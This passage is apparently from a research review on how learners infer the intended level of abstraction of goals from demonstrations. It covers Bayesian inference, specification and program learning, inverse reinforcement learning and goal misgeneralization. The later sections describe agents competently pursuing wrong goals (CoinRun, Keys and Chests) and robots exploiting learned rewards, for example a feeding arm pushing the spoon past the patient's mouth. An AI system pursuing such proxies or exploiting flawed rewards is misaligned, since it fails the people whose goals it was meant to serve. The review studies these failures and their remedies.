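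Each goal in these mazes was a single place, so nobody had to choose between a narrow goal and a broader one that contained it. The experiments support using costs and passed-over options to infer goals, but applying that result to levels of abstraction is an extrapolation.

### What random behaviour would achieve

Counting objects is straightforward for mugs, but it's less clear how to measure the size of a goal such as "put the mug on the coaster without spilling". Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, treat a goal as a specification, meaning the set of action sequences that count as success. They measure its size by how often someone acting at random would satisfy it. If *k* of *n* demonstrations satisfy a specification, *s* is the demonstrator's success rate and *r* is the rate for random behaviour, the specification's score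 is

$$\left(\frac{s}{r}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-s}{1-r}\right)^{n-k}$$

This leaves out a factor that is the same for every specification, and the second term counts as 1 when there are no failures. The learner estimates *s* from the demonstrations as *k*/*n*. Three successes out of three give a score of 8 if random behaviour would succeed half the time and 8,000 if it would succeed 5% of the time, so success is weaker evidence for a goal that is easy to achieve by accident.

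In the kitchen, someone who picks up one of the 240 objects at random gets a mug 5% of the time and a blue mug 1.7% of the time. Three blue mugs therefore give "mugs" a score of 8,000 and "blue mugs" a score of 216,000. This is the same 27 to 1 ratio as under the size principle.

A goal can also score highest when one action doesn't fit it. If the demonstrator loads three mugs of mixed colours and a plate, "mugs" scores 888 even though the plate doesn't fit, while "tableware", which fits all four objects, scores 256. With equal priors, the learner would treat the plate as a mistake.

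If a goal's size is measured by how often random behaviour satisfies it, that size depends on how long each demonstration lasts. Given more time, a robot moving at random is more likely to reach a charging point, but also more likely to break something. So as demonstrations get longer, reaching the charger becomes weaker evidence for the goal "reach the charger", and breaking nothing becomes stronger evidence for "never break anything".

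Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that among nested specifications satisfied by the same demonstrations, the narrowest scores highest. Their method has no default level to counteract this, so it behaves like the subset principle and would choose "blue mugs" after one blue mug. How narrow the chosen specification can be depends on which ones the designer supplies. If the list included "exactly the movements in these demonstrations", that specification would score highest.

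The experiment used a small grid with water, lava, drying tiles and charging tiles. The simulated robot already knew that it should recharge and avoid lava. Five demonstrations had to convey one more rule, that the robot must dry off after being in water before it recharges. The method picked exactly this rule from 930 candidates in about 95 seconds. By contrast, a numerical reward learned in a simpler version of the grid could send the robot into the lava when one charging tile was removed. The method's result covers one rule on one grid, and the candidates included the correct rule.

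The later paper *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) adds the missing prior over specifications explicitly. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) combines priors with a simpler likelihood that depends only on how many requirements the specification joins with "and". This likelihood requires no knowledge of the environment, but it treats demanding and trivial requirements alike. Where the true specification was available, including in a real table-setting task, the method inferred specifications up to 90% similar to it.

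### Goals written as programs

A fixed list can't include every goal someone might have. A learner can instead build goals by combining terms from a small vocabulary, and treat each goal as a short program. Joining conditions with "and" usually narrows a goal, so "blue and mug" covers fewer objects than "mug". Joining them with "or" usually broadens it, as in "mug or plate". "Any" replaces a particular object with a category, turning "fetch this mug" into "fetch any mug". A program can also distinguish "any" from "all", so it can represent both making tea for one, which takes any mug, and washing up, which involves all the used ones.

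The number of possible programs is unlimited, so the learner needs a prior, usually one that favours short programs. If each extra word halves a program's prior probability, "mug" (one word) is favoured over "blue and mug" (three words) by 4 to 1, close to the 5 to 1 in the original kitchen priors. "(Blue and mug) or toaster" has five words. After three random picks that are all blue mugs, "blue and mug" is favoured over it by nearly 8 to 1. The learner therefore gives odd groupings little weight without anyone excluding them by hand.

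A prior that prefers short programs favours whichever level of abstraction the vocabulary can express briefly, which may not be the broadest. For example, "mug or plate" covers more than "mug" but is longer, so the prior favours "mug".

In *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (2017), Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues combined a length penalty of this kind with inverse planning and compared the results with people's judgments. Their programs join places with "and", "or" and "then". For each program, the model lists the sequences of visits that satisfy it. Someone who wants either coffee and milk or just tea, and then a scone, has three options: coffee, milk, scone; milk, coffee, scone; or tea, scone. The model assumes that people usually choose the option with the lowest cost relative to its reward.

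The researchers showed 33 people 19 maps on which an agent visited up to three places, on one or two days. People rated how likely it was that the agent had each of three desires. In one trial, the agent visited A and then C. "A then C" and "A and C" both explain this and are equally long, but "A and C" allows two equally efficient orders. If we ignore inefficient routes, someone who wants A and C in any order would visit A first only half the time, so the trip favours "A then C" by 2 to 1. A second identical day raises this to 4 to 1. People also favoured the ordered desire, more strongly after two days.

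The model's predictions correlated 0.92 with people's ratings, compared with 0.80 for a version that used the length penalty but ignored efficiency. The test somewhat favored the model, because people rated only the three desires it had ranked highest for each map and could not suggest goals it had missed. The researchers also left "any", "if" and "not" for later work, so the experiment did not test generalizing from one mug to any mug.

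### From toy games to people's own goals

In *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2019) used similar programs to teach machines six games in which the player clicks on squares of a grid. One game required fencing something in, and another was the matchstick game Nim. The programs described which squares to click, and the prior favoured programs with few, simple parts. With five or fewer demonstrations, the method could learn to play new versions of all six games perfectly, while the neural networks of the time memorized the training games and failed on new ones. Removing the prior made the results worse.

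Silver and colleagues got negative examples from purely positive demonstrations by treating every square the player could have clicked but didn't as a wrong choice. This method uses passed-over options more crudely than inverse planning does. If two moves are equally good, the player can make only one, and the method wrongly marks the other as bad. The researchers accept this because such cases make up a small fraction of the negative examples. The fraction might be larger in the kitchen, where someone making one cup of tea leaves eleven mugs untouched, most of which would have done just as well.

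The method also learns actions without learning the goal behind them. A program for clicking squares can win on a larger grid, but if the rules changed so that the same clicks no longer won, the program couldn't be used to work out new clicks because it doesn't represent the goal.

Researchers supplied the goals in these studies, but in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues asked people to invent their own for a game of launching a ball among bins, portals and conveyor belts. One person wanted to land the ball in a grey basket, with bonus points for breaking boxes. The team translated 394 such goals into programs that award points. To infer a goal, they calculated how many points every combination of power and angle would earn and assumed that people favour shots that score well or come close.

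The test covered 354 goals, each demonstrated at least six times by its inventor. The method had to pick the right goal from two to eight that people had invented for the same layout, and its accuracy was well above chance in every case. It used no prior over goals, so the result reflects only how well each goal explained the shots.

Among people's own goals, more complicated programs tended to reward a slightly larger share of the possible shots (a correlation of 0.22 with the number of conditions), apparently because people often added conditions as bonuses. Few earlier models allow for such partial success. Davidson and colleagues note that their method still assumes the demonstrator is aiming for the best score, though people may deliberately show a range of outcomes when teaching.

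### Proposing goals and checking them

Choosing among eight goals is much easier than coming up with the right one. In the robot learning study with the mug on a coaster, Zandonati and colleagues used a vision-language model to propose possible goals, written as programs, from a demonstration. A planner then computed how someone with each goal would have acted, and the system scored each goal by how sensible the demonstrated plan looked in comparison. The model used these scores to propose better goals, and the cycle repeated.

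The planner helps separate the goal from steps that were only needed to reach it. In one demonstration, the robot moves a green circle before taking an object of a different colour to the top-right corner. Without a planner, a learner might conclude that the green circle is part of the task. A planner can find that the circle was in the way, so someone who cared only about the other object would have moved the circle too.

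The researchers built 35 tasks in a simulated two-dimensional workspace, 25 easy and 10 hard. With three demonstrations of each easy task, the system succeeded in 59% of new situations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which proposed the goals for the system, succeeded in 22% without the planner. On the hard tasks, the full system identified the intended goal more than 3.5 times as often as the model alone, though both did worse than on the easy tasks.

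In one example, the level of abstraction changed as the system saw more demonstrations. The task was to move the smallest object to the centre, and in the first demonstration that object was an orange triangle. The system's leading guesses were to move the triangle, all the orange objects or the orange triangle. After demonstrations in two more scenes, it settled on moving the smallest object by area. The additional scenes separated properties that had coincided in the first, as a white mug in the dishwasher would.

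The system succeeded at tasks more often than it identified the intended goal. Zandonati and colleagues attribute this partly to explanations that were too specific, such as "top-right corner" when the goal was any top corner. A robot that always uses the top-right corner will pass a test that accepts any top corner, but it would be stuck if someone left a box there.

### When the learner's assumptions are wrong

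In the one-demonstration version of that example, none of the system's ten final hypotheses was correct, yet the first three had nearly all the probability. Posterior probabilities add up to one over the learner's hypotheses, whether or not these include the true goal. A poor fit can sometimes indicate that the true goal is missing, but these three goals fitted the demonstration well. Similarly, if the demonstrator fetched the blue mug because it was the largest, and the learner has no hypotheses about size, it will infer with high confidence that she likes blue.

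The vocabulary matters even when it can express the right goal. Suppose a programmer gives the robot the word "delft" for the four blue mugs and "plain" for the other eight, but no word for mugs in general. "Blue mugs" then takes one word and "mugs" takes three ("delft or plain"), so the prior favours the narrow goal by 4 to 1. After one random blue mug, the odds for the narrow goal rise to 12 to 1. If the basic words were "mug" and "blue", the odds after the same mug would be 4 to 3 for the broad goal.

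Zandonati and colleagues' system has a fixed vocabulary too, and it relies on a detailed description of the environment that takes experts considerable work to write. It also has a complete view of the scene, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have.

Inverse planning also assumes that the demonstrator knew her options and weighed their costs. But she may not have noticed the red mug. If there is a 10% chance of that, the probability of the long walk under "any mug" rises from 0.018 to 0.116, and the evidence for "a blue mug" falls from 56:1 to less than 9:1. Repeated walks would still strengthen the evidence if she overlooked the red mug independently each time. But if there is a 10% chance that she always goes to the far shelf out of habit, no number of walks can favour "a blue mug" by more than 10:1, for the same reason that repeated recordings from a kitchen with only blue mugs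 add little evidence.

### Exceptions and errors

It is hard to infer a demonstrator's habits and lapses together with her goal, because different combinations can predict the same actions. If she never washes the mug on her desk, she may have a broad goal that includes the mug but keep forgetting it, or she may want it left there and be acting without error. Both explanations predict the same washing-up and need about one extra clause, so a preference for short explanations hardly helps.

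Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person as a reward function, which scores what she does in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The learner sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, such as one that ignores the reward function and always produces the same behaviour. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, because this is true even if the learner knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

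They then ask whether simplicity could settle the matter, measuring it by the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function yields the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a few extra instructions are enough to turn a description of the behaviour into any of these explanations:

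- She values nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour anyway.
- She values doing exactly what she does at every moment, and never makes a mistake.
- She values the opposite of everything she does, and always chooses the worst action.

All three are therefore close to the simplest possible explanations. A sensible account of the demonstrator would have to include more, such as which mugs she forgets and how often. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an account would be more complex than the three above, even for a learner who already knows her behaviour. Their reason is that deciding what counts as a bias involves many judgments that vary between cultures and even within one person. They call this part a conjecture and support it with informal arguments.

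The result about reversed goals doesn't need the conjecture. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in the sensible account leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the description only slightly longer. A learner that relies on simplicity alone therefore can't tell someone who wants clean mugs from someone who wants dirty ones but acts in exactly the wrong way to get them.

One reply is that simplicity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that a language could have a one-symbol name for the sensible account, and that the same account can be arbitrarily longer in one language than in another. They limit their claim to languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign. That restriction seems fair, and someone who designed a language to make the sensible account short would already need to know the answer.

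The better reply is that nobody relies on simplicity alone. People constantly judge what others want and when they have made mistakes, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share further assumptions, which they call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They suggest finding a minimal set of these. They also mention work in which a learner first assumes that a person is noisily rational, then adjusts its model of the person's planning to account for systematic errors.

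The methods in this section all make such assumptions. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues found the reversal problem in their formula, whose approximate form gives a specification and its opposite the same score. They solved it by requiring the demonstrator to do at least as well as chance. Zandonati and colleagues get much of the common sense about which goals are plausible from a model trained on human writing and images.

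Assuming only that the demonstrator does better than chance is enough to rule out that she wants dirty mugs. It doesn't help explain the mug on the desk, because she does far better than chance under either explanation. The learner could watch how she reacts when she finds the mug. If she groans and carries it to the kitchen, most people would conclude that she had forgotten it, but the learner can conclude this only if it already assumes that people groan at their own mistakes.

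## How reward learners and imitators generalize too narrowly or too broadly

The planners in the previous section chose among goals that someone had listed or that a small vocabulary could express. Most robots that learn from demonstrations instead use neural networks, which can represent a very wide range of goals, including many that nobody could put into words.

In imitation learning, the network learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains the network to match the demonstrator's actions as closely as possible. The network never represents a goal, and small errors can lead the robot into situations that no demonstration covered, where it makes larger errors.

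In inverse reinforcement learning, the network learns a reward function, which scores situations. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy by trial and error to maximize that reward. If the reward matches what the demonstrator wanted, the robot can work out new actions when the kitchen changes.

### Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) gives the example of a person guiding a robot arm as it carries a coffee mug across a table. From this one movement, the robot could infer that it should stay close to the person, avoid a laptop, do both, or move in curves.

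The standard way to choose among rewards is the maximum-entropy method. It assumes that the demonstrator picks a trajectory τ, a whole course of movement, with probability

$$p(\tau \mid R) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}}$$

where *R*(τ) is the trajectory's total reward. The formula has the same form as the one for the tea-maker's choice of mug, with reward in place of cost. The learner looks for the reward function that makes the demonstrations most probable. The sum runs over every possible trajectory, so a reward function fits worse if it also gives high scores to many trajectories that the demonstrator didn't choose. This works like the size principle, but without a prior to hold it back.

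Suppose the demonstrator loads three different blue mugs, and the network can assign any score to each of the kitchen's 240 objects. The best fit gives a high score to those three mugs and a very low score to everything else. Each pick then has a probability of 1/3, compared with 1/4 if the reward covers all four blue mugs and 1/12 if it covers all mugs. The three picks together are therefore 2.4 times as likely under the three-mug reward as under the blue-mug reward, and 64 times as likely as under the all-mug reward.

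Real networks tend to give similar scores to similar inputs, so the fourth blue mug also gets some reward. The amount depends on the network and on how it encodes the scene, and neither is evidence of what the demonstrator wants.

More demonstrations don't always resolve the ambiguity, as in the test kitchen where every mug was blue. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) calls some such ambiguities structural and studies how to teach a reward across several environments instead of one.

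Even a correct reward function doesn't guarantee a policy with the right goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why with a bound. Suppose the reward in each training situation lies between 0 and 1, and a substitute goal leads to different behaviour in only a fraction α of the situations. A policy that pursues the substitute perfectly loses at most α on average. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within ε of the optimum and ε is at least α, it may have found a policy that pursues the substitute. For example, if one training kitchen in 200 contains a clean mug, a robot that loads clean mugs along with dirty ones loses at most 0.5% of the maximum score.

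### Narrow, broad and sideways failures

A demonstrator who wants dirty mugs washed might take them from the left of the sink in every demonstration. A robot can infer the wrong goal from this in several ways.

| Failure | What the robot loads | What would expose the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Dirty mugs, but only from the left of the sink | She loads a dirty mug from the table |
| Too broad | All mugs, clean or dirty | She leaves a clean mug on the shelf |
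| Sideways | Anything to the left of the sink | She loads a dirty mug from the table, or leaves a cookbook by the sink |

In a narrow failure, the learner ties the goal to positions, objects or paths that happened to occur in the demonstrations. In a broad failure, it drops one of the goal's conditions. In a sideways failure, it replaces the goal with a feature that correlated with it during training. Another positive example can correct a narrow or sideways failure, but only what the demonstrator leaves alone can reveal a broad one.

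### Rewards that cling to the demonstrated path

*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed rewards generalizing too narrowly in a task where a point had to move to the centre of a flat area. Four demonstrations approached the centre from different directions. Maximum-entropy methods learned an X-shaped reward, high along the four paths and uniformly low elsewhere. New policies trained on these rewards from starting positions between the arms of the X finished at an average squared distance of 0.36 to 1.60 from the centre, though the results varied widely between runs.

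Their own method finished at 0.04. It trains a policy on the current reward, compares the policy's actions with the demonstrator's, and adjusts the reward so that the next policy matches the demonstrator better. Because the policy explores while it learns, the reward has to guide it from places that no demonstration visited. The learned reward looked like a smooth bowl centred on the goal.

They also tested a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in space. The 100 demonstrations covered points inside a cube with 20-centimetre sides, and the tests used larger cubes. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is a maximum-entropy method.

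| Side of the test cube | BC-IRL | AIRL | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 86% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 35% |

Only about 5% of the largest cube lies inside the original one, so a 76% success rate is a real improvement. The comparison with cloning is less fair, because the two reward methods trained new policies in the larger cubes while the cloned policy had no training there. When Szot and colleagues transferred the BC-IRL policy without retraining it, it succeeded 48% of the time in the largest cube.

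The peak of AIRL's X-shaped reward was close to the right place, but the flat regions around the X gave the policy little guidance. With three times as much practice, a policy trained on this reward got within a squared distance of 0.08 of the centre. A narrow reward can slow a robot's learning without teaching it the wrong goal.

Newer robots still often generalize too narrowly. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements, and researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Recent models score well above 90% on it, but according to *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), such scores largely reflect memorized responses. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) found that earlier policies coped well with changes in the objects' appearance but were sensitive to changes in their starting positions. In *Decoupling the Declarative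 from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), rearranging the objects cut a newer model's success rate by 21.3 percentage points, to 67.3%.

That paper attributes the drop to the model's limited ability to adapt its movements to unfamiliar placements. If so, the robot may have the right goal but lack the skill to reach it. A failed grasp at a mug's old position doesn't show whether the goal or the skill was at fault.

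*RageVLA* (2026) describes a remedy that randomizes the position and orientation of every object and fixture during training. It also gives the policy a list of the objects and their positions, because varied data helps only if the policy can tell what has varied. As the researchers moved objects further from their original places, this policy's performance fell far more slowly than that of π0.5, a leading model.

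### Collecting keys and overshooting the mouth

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that generalized too broadly, learning to collect keys even when there were not enough chests to use them on. The agent played a maze game called Keys and Chests, in which it earned a reward for each chest it opened and used up a key each time. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys earned nothing and took time to fetch.

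Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how much contrary experience the agent needs. Their usual levels had three keys and ten chests, and their test levels had ten keys and three chests. With standard training, agents kept putting too much effort into keys until about 10% of the training levels were like the test levels. The agent's goal was also too low on the chain of means and ends. Keys matter only because they open chests, but the agent pursued keys whether or not they helped it open chests.

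Learned reward functions can also leave out conditions. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward functions on a simulated judge's preferences between pairs of trajectories instead of on demonstrations. One task was to feed a patient with a spoon. Nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, so ranking them by how far back the spoon was gave much the same order as ranking them by how close it was to the mouth.

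The network learned the first rule, which doesn't require stopping at the mouth. It ranked 97.6% of new pairs correctly, yet the robot it trained moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. That robot succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward. Because the learned reward keeps rising beyond the mouth, it pushes the robot to go as far past the mouth as it can. A yes-or-no goal that accepted every position from the mouth backwards would have let the robot stop at the mouth.

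### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent stays competent while pursuing the wrong goal. It had learned from the true reward, so an error in the reward can't explain the failure.

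When the coin is at the end of a level, one run satisfies both "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". In other levels, the agent can reach one without reaching the other, so neither goal is a broader version of the other. Telling this agent to generalize more cautiously or more boldly therefore would not help.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Even a coin slightly short of the end distinguishes the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end.

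It is hard to tell from behaviour how far an agent has learned the wrong goal. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since the route to the end often passes through the coin. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, examined the internals of an agent trained on the game and found signs that it didn't represent the coin at all.

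The agent might have learned to head for the tall wall beside the coin rather than to reach the right-hand end. Further tests by Langosco and colleagues favoured "move right", but they had to infer the agent's goal from its behaviour, which is the same kind of inference the agent's designers would want it to make about their goals.

Another of their experiments had no clear right answer. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. A yellow line is an example of both "yellow things" and "lines", just as a blue mug is an example of both "blue things" and "mugs", and nothing in the agent's training favoured either category. The agent preferred colour, whereas two-year-olds extending a new name to other objects prefer shape.

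Robots that receive written instructions can make the same kind of substitution. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) kept a familiar scene but changed the instruction to name a different object. In nearly all the trials examined, the model still fetched the original object. For example, when told to pick up the butter, it picked up the alphabet soup. The scene had always predicted the task in training, so the model could do well there without using the instruction. Good scores on reworded instructions are therefore weaker evidence that a model follows instructions, since rewording doesn't affect a model that ignores them.

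### When high accuracy hides the mistake

Tien and colleagues found more such substitutions in learned rewards. They trained each reward function on 52,326 comparisons and gave it all the necessary information.

| Task | New pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
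| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The true reward depended on the arm's distance from the target and the effort it used, but the network had also learned to reward some of the arm's movement. The learned reward was 45 for the spinning policy and 3.4 for a policy that usually reached the target, so poor policy training did not cause this behavior.

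A test on new pairs doesn't detect this because the pairs come from the same collection of trajectories, where the irrelevant features still correlate with success. Reinforcement learning then searches for whatever scores highest, which it finds where that correlation breaks down. Removing the irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy but only slightly raised accuracy on new pairs. The more of these inputs the researchers left in, the worse the policy became.

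### Seeking out the revealing cases

If training levels rarely separate the intended goal from a substitute, one remedy is to look for the levels that do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret, the gap between the best possible result in a level θ and the result of the current policy π:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here *V* is the average reward a policy earns. The policy trains on levels that an adversary picks for their high regret. An agent that ignores the coin has no regret when the coin is at the end and high regret when it is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps picking levels where it is elsewhere. The researchers prove that if training gets within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the policy will be within ε of the best result on any mixture of the available levels.

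Their experiments came close to this in some cases. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training produced agents that headed for the corner unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The strongest, which could also edit levels, was robust in all three test games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

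That version calculated regret exactly by solving each maze, which isn't possible in a real kitchen. When the same adversary had to estimate regret from the agent's past scores, it did worse than ordinary training on Keys and Chests. The agent rarely did well by chance in levels with few chests, so the best possible score was hard to estimate.

The method also requires a reliable reward in the unusual levels. It can stop an agent from swapping a known goal for a substitute, but a learner can't use it to work out whether white mugs belong in the dishwasher if all the demonstrations used blue ones. Someone would have to answer that, perhaps when the robot asks.

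### Letting a language model choose the features

Another approach is to remove irrelevant features before the robot learns. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to choose which features to keep. A user describes the task, such as "bring me a fruit", and the model marks each type of object and each colour that might appear as relevant or not. The system then reduces the camera image to a mask showing only the relevant objects, and behavioural cloning learns from the masks. An apple and a pear look much alike to the policy, and a drill beside them does not appear in the mask.

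In simulated tasks, policies trained this way succeeded more often than ordinary cloning at every number of demonstrations tested, from 10 to 50. They also coped better with new object colours and distracting objects. Spot, a legged robot with an arm, needed only one demonstration per task. For instance, after an operator used remote control to guide it through throwing away a soda can, it could do the same with a new object, such as a water bottle. It completed both of its tasks consistently, and most failures occurred because the software couldn't describe an object it had detected.

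The mask is all the policy sees, so a feature that the language model wrongly removes is lost. Hwang and colleagues use a gentler version for learning rewards. Their language model also marks which of the 19 numbers describing a scene are relevant, but the reward network still receives all of them. During training, the method adds small random changes to the irrelevant numbers and penalizes the network if its reward changes:

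$$\text{loss} = \text{misfit to demonstrations} + \lambda \sum_{s}\sum_{j} (1-m_j)\,\bigl|R(s^{(j)}) - R(s)\bigr|$$

Here *m*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if number *j* is relevant and 0 otherwise, *s*<sup>(j)</sup> is the scene *s* with number *j* changed, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When the language model made mistakes, the penalty worked better than deleting the numbers.

The method generalized well to new arrangements of objects with as few as five demonstrations per preference. A method that used the instruction without masks needed, on average, 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. The network had also trained on many other preferences, so it was not learning from five demonstrations alone.

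People often give vague instructions, such as "Stay away", without saying from what. Given only these, the language model marked too much as relevant. It marked 91% of the relevant numbers, but only 53% of the numbers it marked were relevant. The researchers then showed it the demonstration alongside the shortest path between the same two points and asked it to explain the difference. If the arm had swung wide of the laptop, the instruction probably meant "Stay away from the laptop". The clarified instructions included the right one 76% of the time, and the share of marked numbers that were relevant rose to 71%. The detour is informative for the same reason as the long walk to fetch a blue mug.

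Hwang and colleagues mostly measured how often the learned reward scored the better of two trajectories higher. Tien and colleagues' results with robots show that success on this measure can guarantee little. Hwang and colleagues' test on a real robot arm is more reassuring. They used the reward to choose the best of a set of recorded trajectories, and the gap between its choices and the best available was 45% smaller than for the method without masks. But choosing well from a fixed set is easier than staying accurate when the robot searches through everything it could do.

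### Learning from related tasks

A robot may have only a few demonstrations of a new target task but many of related tasks. In *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang (2026) gave simulated robots between 2 and 25 demonstrations of each target task and 200 of each of several related tasks. The robots could practise the target task but not the related ones.

Their reward has two parts. A network called a discriminator looks at a demonstration and an action in a particular situation, and judges whether the action suits the demonstrated task. A second network estimates how many steps the robot is from behaviour like the demonstrator's. For a move from situation *s* to *s′* by action *a*, the reward is

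$$R = d(s,a) + \lambda\,[\,p(s) - p(s')\,]$$

where *d* is the discriminator's score and *p* is the estimated distance. The second part rewards the robot for getting back on track, so the reward gives it something to follow in the regions that were flat around Szot and colleagues' X.

Across nine tasks, the robots succeeded 81.2% of the time on new arrangements of objects and starting positions, an average of 24.7 percentage points more than the best competing method for each task. With two demonstrations, they solved a maze 94% of the time, though an earlier method managed 96%. With five, they opened a drawer 94% of the time. They stacked one coloured block on another only 62% of the time, even with 25 demonstrations. Some results varied widely between runs.

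The related tasks provide the contrasts that positive demonstrations lack. In the stacking experiment, the target was purple on blue, and the related tasks were purple on green, black on blue and green on white. The discriminator learned to treat actions from those tasks as wrong for the target, so it learned that the colours of both blocks matter. The blocks started in random places in every task, so it could also learn to ignore position. In effect, it learns an overhypothesis about which differences matter.

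Some of the contrasts are misleading, since reaching for the purple block is also the right first step in the purple-on-green task. Going from two related tasks to four improved stacking, but going from four to eight did not. Only the target task had few demonstrations. Each manipulation task, such as opening the drawer, also drew on 2,000 demonstrations of ten other tasks.

### Where each remedy gets its level

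One test of whether a method infers its level of abstraction from demonstrations is whether different demonstrations would change that level. Suppose the user says "load the mugs" but loads only blue ones from a sink full of mugs. If the mask from Peng and colleagues' language model marks all mugs as relevant and hides their colour, no number of demonstrations can teach the policy to load only the blue ones. The level comes from the user's words and the language model's background knowledge. This is often sensible because the words are also evidence, but it makes the mask a very strong prior. Hwang and colleagues' penalty lets the network depart somewhat from the mask, and their clarification step uses the demonstration to interpret the user's words.

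Designers who randomize object placement, as in *RageVLA*, have decided in advance that position shouldn't matter. They set that part of the level of abstraction through the training data, so the robot doesn't infer it from the demonstrator. A robot trained this way might struggle with a demonstrator who wants only the mugs on the left washed.

In BC-IRL, the demonstrations influence the reward everywhere, but they don't determine how the reward extends to places they never visited. The method favours rewards that help a policy learn, and in the point task this produced a reward that rose smoothly towards the goal. If every mug in a kitchen were blue, nothing in the method would indicate whether the goal applied to all mugs or only blue ones.

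Liu and Zhang's method comes closest to learning the right level of abstraction, but it learns much of it from other tasks, which the designers choose. Changing those tasks could change what the robot infers from the same few demonstrations. If colour mattered in every related task, the discriminator would probably be sensitive to colour in the next one too, regardless of what the demonstrator wanted.

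A robot may not need to commit to a single level of abstraction. Fitzgerald, Goel and Thomaz (2021) argue in *Abstraction in data-sparse task transfer* that the right level depends on how much the new scene differs from the old one. If someone moves the bowl, a robot that has learned to scoop can keep its motion and aim it at the new location. If someone replaces the scoop, the robot has to replan the motion. In their experiments with a real robot, more general descriptions of a task applied to more scenes but needed more information before the robot could act on them. For example, "load the mugs" still applies when the owner buys new mugs, but the robot has to find out how to grip them.

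## How language models generalize from prompts and fine-tuning examples

Users can give a language model examples in the prompt, the text it reads before answering. These examples don't change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so they don't affect other conversations. Developers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on examples, which changes its weights. The effects last and can affect conversations about quite different subjects.

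A prompt can pose the dishwasher problem directly by listing three blue mugs and asking whether a white one belongs too. Fine-tuning examples usually contain no such question. Each pairs a request with an answer, and training makes that answer more probable. Many changes to the weights would do this, and they can lead to very different behaviour on other requests.

### Numbers and cities in a prompt

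In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) tested whether five models favour narrower hypotheses as examples accumulate. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and the smaller open models Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They played the number game, in which players guess which numbers a computer program will accept, and a new version about cities.

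In the number game, the researchers compared the models' answers with people's answers from a public dataset. They used 146 sets of up to four numbers, each consistent with at least two of 33 hypotheses such as "even" and "powers of two". The city game had 181 sets drawn from 500 well-known cities, with 18 hypotheses and no human answers for comparison. Frankfurt and Marseille, for example, fit both "European cities" (116 of the 500) and "cities in the northern hemisphere" (449), so the size principle favours "European cities" by 15 to 1.

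The researchers used three kinds of prompt:

- The plain prompt gave the examples and asked whether the program would also produce another number or city.
- The chain-of-thought prompt first showed two solved problems whose answers named a shared property, such as divisibility by 3.
- The knowledge prompt listed the relevant properties of every example and of the number or city in question.

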